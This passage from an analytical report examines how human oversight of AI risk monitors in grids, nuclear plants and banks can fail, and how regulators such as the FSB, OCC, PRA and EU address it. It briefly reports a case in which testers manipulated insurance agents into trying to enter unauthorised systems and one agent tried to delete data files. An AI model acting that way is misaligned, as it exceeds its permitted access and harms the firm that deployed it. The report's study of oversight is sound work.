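Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a way to keep people checking an automated system's decisions. Their system for submarine crews estimates how busy the crew is from the vessel's own data, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships. When the crew is busy, the system handles more of the low-value cybersecurity alerts itself. Because this could train people to approve its decisions without checking them, they require a record of every alert the system handled alone and periodic reviews in which a person must examine a sample of cases. They have not yet tested the design with crews.

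Forced review might well preserve the habit of looking, but a grid company would learn almost nothing from it about the monitor's miss rate. The monitor is silent for about 8,670 hours a year, and it misses a danger in only one of those hours every five years. If operators reviewed a random 1% of silent hours, they would find a missed danger about once in 500 years. They would also soon learn that the sample almost never contains a danger. The company should therefore add planted dangers to the sample and choose more of the real cases from hours when the monitor's score was just below the alarm threshold.

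### When safety analysts use AI too

The whole case depends on the list of stated dangers. Safety analysts draw up such lists, and many now use language models to help. If a danger is missing from the list, nobody will simulate it, plant it or count it as a miss.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that an AI draft can narrow analysts' thinking in four ways. The draft determines what kinds of hazard seem relevant. Analysts spend most of their time checking what is in it instead of looking for what it left out. They doubt ideas of their own that the AI did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the work.

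Siddique puts numbers on this with a simple model. An analyst working alone finds 85% of hazards, and the AI finds 65%. When the analyst reviews an AI draft, each of the four effects reduces the chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed, to 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of what it was. The share of hazards they find together is then

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68

This is 17 percentage points worse than the analyst alone. The model gives these results for the different ways of working:

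| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One analyst without AI | 85% |
| The AI writes a draft and the analyst reviews it | 68% |
| The AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| The analyst writes a draft and the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured the four effects in safety work. Only the 88% figure allows for blind spots that the analysts and the AI share, so it isn't good evidence that three analysts would do worse than one who writes first. The calculation also cuts the analyst's time by 40% when the AI writes the draft but not when the analyst does. With the same cut, an analyst who writes first would find only 67% of hazards, about the same as one who reviews an AI draft. In this model, then, writing first helps only if managers leave enough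 time to do it properly.

Siddique also calculates how good the AI would have to be for an analyst reviewing its drafts to do as well as one working alone. The paper gives 74%, but its formula yields about 84%. Newer models may reach that level on some tasks, but this would be hard to confirm because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check them against.

The idea is plausible even without the numbers. It resembles the finding that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance, and it suggests useful questions for an outside assessor. Two hazard lists can look identical even though analysts thought hard about one and only tidied the other. Siddique would have assessors ask which way of working produced each part of the analysis, whether the AI was good enough for that use, and which hazards came from people and which from the AI. A grid company could easily answer these questions if it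 kept each analyst's first draft.

Stein describes a similar problem among the regulators who review safety evidence. An AI system might compare a long application with the rules and flag what is missing, and reviewers may gradually come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that there is no issue. Nuclear reviews take months and involve several layers of staff who have to give written reasons, so people have more chances to catch an error than they would in a control room. But each reviewer may assume that somebody else has checked, and a written reason is no safeguard if the reviewer copied it from the AI. Existing US nuclear guidance on human factors covers the systems that plants use, not the regulator's own work.

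Few nuclear regulators use AI this way on a large scale yet, so Stein's warning rests on evidence from medicine, aviation and the military. The remedies are modest: a qualified person should assess findings that matter to safety before seeing the AI's view, reviewers should do some work without AI, and auditors should examine the whole process as well as the software.

If the same language model helps to build the monitor, list the dangers and review the finished assurance case, a danger it tends to miss could be absent from all three, and the monitor would still pass every test. Having a different model review the case may help, but a person who has not seen either model's output is a more independent check.

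### Do advisory monitors need less proof?

Developers often describe a monitor as advisory, meaning that it only adds warnings, while the existing alarms stay on and the operators keep their authority. It seems reasonable to ask for less proof of such a monitor. If an extra alarm changed nothing else, it could only reduce the number of missed dangers, and years of testing would delay the benefits of a useful one. Existing alarms and operators have rarely had to pass a 300-event test either. Even Stein, who is mainly concerned with overreliance, would require independent checking only where the consequences of an undetected error are serious enough to justify it.

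Adding an alarm can also lead operators to stop looking for dangers themselves. Suppose they stop looking altogether but act on every alarm. They would then miss 5% of dangers, down from 20% without the monitor. But suppose also that the 5% are all of a kind absent from the monitor's training data, and that operators working alone would have caught 60% of these. With the monitor, they catch none. The control room now misses fewer dangers overall but more of the unfamiliar ones, which may be the most likely to cause a large blackout.

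Bad advice can also hurt more than good advice helps. Stein cites a study of clinicians in 13 US states in which an accurate AI model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. If those effects held generally, advice would do more harm than good once it was wrong more than about 20% to 28% of the time. Extra alarms also draw attention away from existing ones. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which cybersecurity teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them.

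A lower standard of proof is defensible for detection, since waiting 75 years for proof would rule out every monitor. It is much harder to defend for claims about how operators respond and what happens when the monitor fails, because adding an alarm can make both worse and the company can test these claims within months. It could plant 60 dangers before the monitor arrives and another 60 six months later, with the monitor set not to flag them, and compare how many the operators catch. This would clearly show a drop as large as the one among the students in the flight simulator, from 97% caught to 59%, but a drop from 80% to 70% could easily be due to chance, so the company would have to keep testing.

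The label "advisory" can also become outdated. A company may later switch off an old alarm, put fewer people on each shift or stop training new staff to work without the monitor, so that its operators depend on the monitor even if it still only gives advice. Srivastava's rules partly guard against this because they rate a danger by what could happen without any safeguards, so a company could not justify a lower rating by saying that a person makes the final decision. A simpler precaution would be to list the old alarms, staffing levels and training as conditions in the assurance case, and to require the fuller proof before the company reduces or removes any of them.

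## Rules and supervisory guidance

Few authorities have written rules specifically for AI risk monitors, so a monitor comes under general rules on AI, on banks' models or on control rooms, depending on what it monitors and how it works. Most of the new financial guidance is voluntary, but the European Union and the North American grid authorities can fine companies that break their rules.

### The Financial Stability Board

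The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published 12 recommended practices for AI in draft in June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. The tenth asks firms to match human oversight to the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use. In the draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), oversight counts as meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The draft lists six common forms:

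| Form | What people do | Example or use |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from an AI that helps with the monitoring | Firms with many AI systems to watch |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot that hands over frustrated customers |
| Human-in-command | Set the limits of the AI's autonomy | AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks themselves |
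| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the AI | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Appeal against the AI's output | A refused loan |

AI-in-the-loop uses AI to monitor other AIs when there is too much work for people to review. The Asian Banker explains that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, so reviewing each decision becomes impractical as agents multiply. But the monitoring AI is itself a risk monitor, with the usual problems. If a bank runs 200 agents that each take 500 steps a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would produce about 100 false alarms daily. Somebody at the bank would still have to judge those alarms and decide how far to trust the monitor when it raises none.

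The FSB also advises firms to look for rubber-stamping by investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. It says firms should also investigate staff whose overrides suggest that the agent is badly misaligned, reward good oversight decisions, and choose people who did not build a system to monitor it.

This could expose a risk officer who approves everything, and so prevent some commission errors. It would do little about omission errors, because when a monitor raises no alarm there is nothing to approve. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, for example, would have left no suspicious pattern of approvals. Enbridge's analysts dismissed leak alarms so often that their record might have looked suspicious, but somebody would still have had to find out which dismissals were wrong. The draft also suggests using overrides to improve the AI, which works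 only if the people are usually right. A leak detector trained on the Enbridge analysts' verdicts might have learned not to raise alarms during shutdowns.

The final report puts more emphasis on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. This strengthens the draft, which had already suggested approval for high-risk actions and for transactions above a certain value. For example, a bank might let an agent delay one suspicious payment on its own but require approval before it freezes a company's accounts.

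The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt staff controls to them. It now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes its warning that agents' abilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. Dropping the advice seems right, because one update may make an agent's good record out of date, while an employee's is some evidence of how that person will behave next month.

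DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final report. In it, testers at a large life insurer manipulated agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The report also names the loss of staff skills as a risk.

The practices are not binding, and firms can adapt them to their size and risk. GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, asked in its response to the draft that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive rules. The law firm Skadden nevertheless expects the practices to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026), so a large international bank would be unwise to ignore them.

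### Model-risk guidance in the United States and Britain

Bank supervisors have a longer tradition of guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because of a model's output. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks check a model's design, compare its output with what happened, and keep monitoring it as markets change. It also recommends that independent experts challenge the model and have enough standing to get it changed.

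Some of this guidance would catch problems described earlier. For example, comparing output with outcomes would have shown that the BIS network's forecasts were less accurate than a simple rule's. The guidance also says banks should consider risks that affect several models at once because they share data or assumptions, but it does not extend this to errors that a model shares with the person checking it. It says that people can misuse a sound model and that users benefit from understanding a model's limits, but it does not recommend that banks measure how well those users decide.

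The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It also excludes simple rule-based software, generative AI and AI agents. If a large US bank built its own version of the BIS monitor, the guidance would cover the neural network but not the language model that reads the news. The analyst would see both outputs together and might well trust the language model's more because it is fluent.

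The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the guidance, that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. It then issued a framework on 4 November to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can move money may therefore need stronger controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

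Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a framework with four illustrative risk tiers, in which riskier uses get more substantive oversight and more rigorous testing. One of the framework's six pillars is evidence that controls keep working. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists human approval of consequential decisions among the controls banks should consider. An examiner could therefore reasonably ask a bank to prove that its approvers catch bad recommendations. But the framework creates no new requirements, so it does not oblige examiners to ask for this proof or banks to test for it.

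US supervisors had begun asking about oversight before the framework came out. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that they were asking whether humans remain involved in key decisions and how banks can shut down autonomous systems. A bank can answer the first question by showing who is responsible for oversight on an organisation chart, but this gives very little evidence of whether those people would notice a mistake.

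In Britain, the main document is SS1/23, a supervisory statement on model risk from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) limits the statement to firms with permission to use internal models, though the PRA expects every firm to manage the risks of its models. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a live expectation "with enforcement bite", so it has more force than its US counterpart. Since April 2026, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) has also required the firms it covers to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23.

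The PRA has not written a separate version of SS1/23 for AI. It discussed the matter with 21 firms in October 2025 (PRA, 2025), and the slides for those meetings included the question of whether existing frameworks were enough (Bank of England, 2025). Participants in the AI Consortium, a group of regulators and industry members, said firms often classify generative AI as high risk under SS1/23 (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They recommended testing the whole system of connected models and components as well as each part, because suppliers can update one part independently. Including the user as well would make this close to a test of the human-machine team.

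The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms and markets, also relies mainly on existing rules. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA expects human oversight, triggers for escalating problems, and senior managers who are personally accountable for AI. The FCA found that some firms added governance only after deployment or failed to adapt their monitoring as systems changed.

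The FCA also says that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near-misses. This could be more valuable than another general call for oversight, because accident investigations lack examples of problems caught in time. Near-miss reports would start to provide them, if staff notice the near-misses and feel safe reporting them.

How well people perform with AI already matters in British finance. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, which mostly supported decisions that people made and carried out.

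### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that a supplier intends as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, but excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

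A monitor that warns of overloads so that operators can prevent a blackout would therefore probably be high-risk. A program that only puts outage requests into a standard format probably would not be, because the Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk. Tools like CAISO's Genie are harder to classify. They read notes and search old records, which sounds preparatory, but if reviewers stop checking the requests a tool passes, its mistakes could contribute to a blackout. A supplier that calls its monitor "advisory" may be tempted to claim the exemption.

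Most financial monitors fall outside the high-risk category. Its entries for private finance cover assessing people's creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Forecasting market stress is not listed, even though a serious mistake could affect far more people than one unfair loan decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Companies that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

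The trial in Pakistan with doctors who had been trained in AI suggested that awareness is a weak defence. The right to override a monitor also does not help an operator who does not realise that the monitor is wrong.

The Act requires suppliers to test a high-risk system against metrics they have set beforehand, but it does not expressly require those tests to include the people who will oversee the system. A regulator could argue that nobody can show "effective" oversight without testing the system and its overseers together, and the technical standards that support the Act could settle whether such tests are required. For now, a supplier could plausibly comply with a good interface, clear instructions and a test of the software alone.

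These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery. A monitor in service before the deadline is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. Grid companies may therefore run some older monitors for years without having to meet Article 14. Once the duties apply, a company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

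### Control rooms and nuclear plants

Control rooms use operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

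The agencies give more specific guidance about operators than most financial regulators do. They warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and that false alarms can distract or overload them. They want people to stay responsible for safety decisions, and they consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for making those decisions. A company that followed this advice would keep manual procedures and a way to bypass the AI, which would help with the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. But the guidance is voluntary, and practising without a monitor does not prepare operators for times when the monitor is running but wrong.

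North American grid standards are mandatory whatever software a control room uses. NERC has no reliability standard specifically for AI monitors, and its 2024 white paper on AI in control rooms is only advice. TOP-010-1(i), the standard on the quality of real-time data and analysis, addresses a failure seen in the 2003 blackout by requiring transmission operators to have a separate monitor that notifies staff when their alarm software fails. An AI tool that supplements those alarms might fall outside this rule, even if operators come to depend on it just as much.

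Another NERC standard, PER-005-2, requires grid companies to verify that operators can perform each of their real-time reliability tasks, and many companies must also use simulations for emergency training. These checks and simulations are a good basis for testing how operators work with a monitor. At present, though, an operator could pass every exercise without the monitor ever missing a danger or giving a wrong diagnosis.

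Nuclear regulators have gone further in testing people and equipment together. In a non-binding 2024 paper on principles for AI in nuclear applications, the US, British and Canadian regulators asked developers to consider how people and organisations will work with the AI. Older US guidance for reviewing control rooms, NUREG-0711, is the more useful precedent. It describes integrated system validation, in which trained crews work through normal operation, accidents and equipment failures in a realistic simulator. Evaluators judge whether the people, hardware and software together meet set performance requirements.

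### Do oversight rules expect too much of people?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, poses the most serious challenge to all these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people are often unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies offer a false sense of security, which helps governments justify using faulty algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the staff who use the algorithms.

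Green wrote about public bodies such as courts and welfare agencies, but the argument carries over well. The experiments on mammograms and simulated flight support the first point. The second fits a grid operator who has formal authority to overrule a monitor but lacks the time, independent data or practice to do so. After an accident, the company could say that a human made the final decision.

Green proposes conditions on using an algorithm rather than simply removing the human. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it. For a power grid, this would put the burden of proof on the company before it installed the monitor, instead of on the operator afterwards.

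Newer guidance partly answers the objection. In its draft, the FSB tells firms to assess whether their overseers are effective, and the OCC's framework covers evidence that controls work. Some regulators also seem to put less weight on human approval as a safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important than human approval. The FCA's emphasis on senior managers also makes it harder to put all the blame on junior staff.

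This is progress, but it falls short of what Green asks for. A firm can check approval records only after it has started using a system, and in a quiet year it has few real dangers to check them against. Accountability may encourage a senior manager to pay for proper testing, but the experiment with pilots suggested that holding people accountable does not ensure that they spot a hidden error.

None of the financial guidance clearly requires firms to test how staff respond when a monitor gives bad advice or misses dangers. The EU AI Act comes closer because it makes effective oversight a legal duty, but it doesn't specify how to show that oversight is effective. NUREG-0711 comes closest because it calls for testing crews and equipment together. However, it is guidance for reviewers, not a law, and it was not written for AI that might give a fluent but wrong diagnosis.

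Regulators could close this gap largely through existing training and reviews. NERC could require companies that use an AI monitor to include its failures in the simulator training they already run, using planted misses and false alarms of the kind described in the previous section. When bank supervisors review a model, they could ask for a similar exercise in which analysts work through old cases with some of the monitor's outputs altered. A company that had never tried such an exercise would have little basis for calling its human oversight effective, though neither exercise would prove that a monitor is safe in a crisis.
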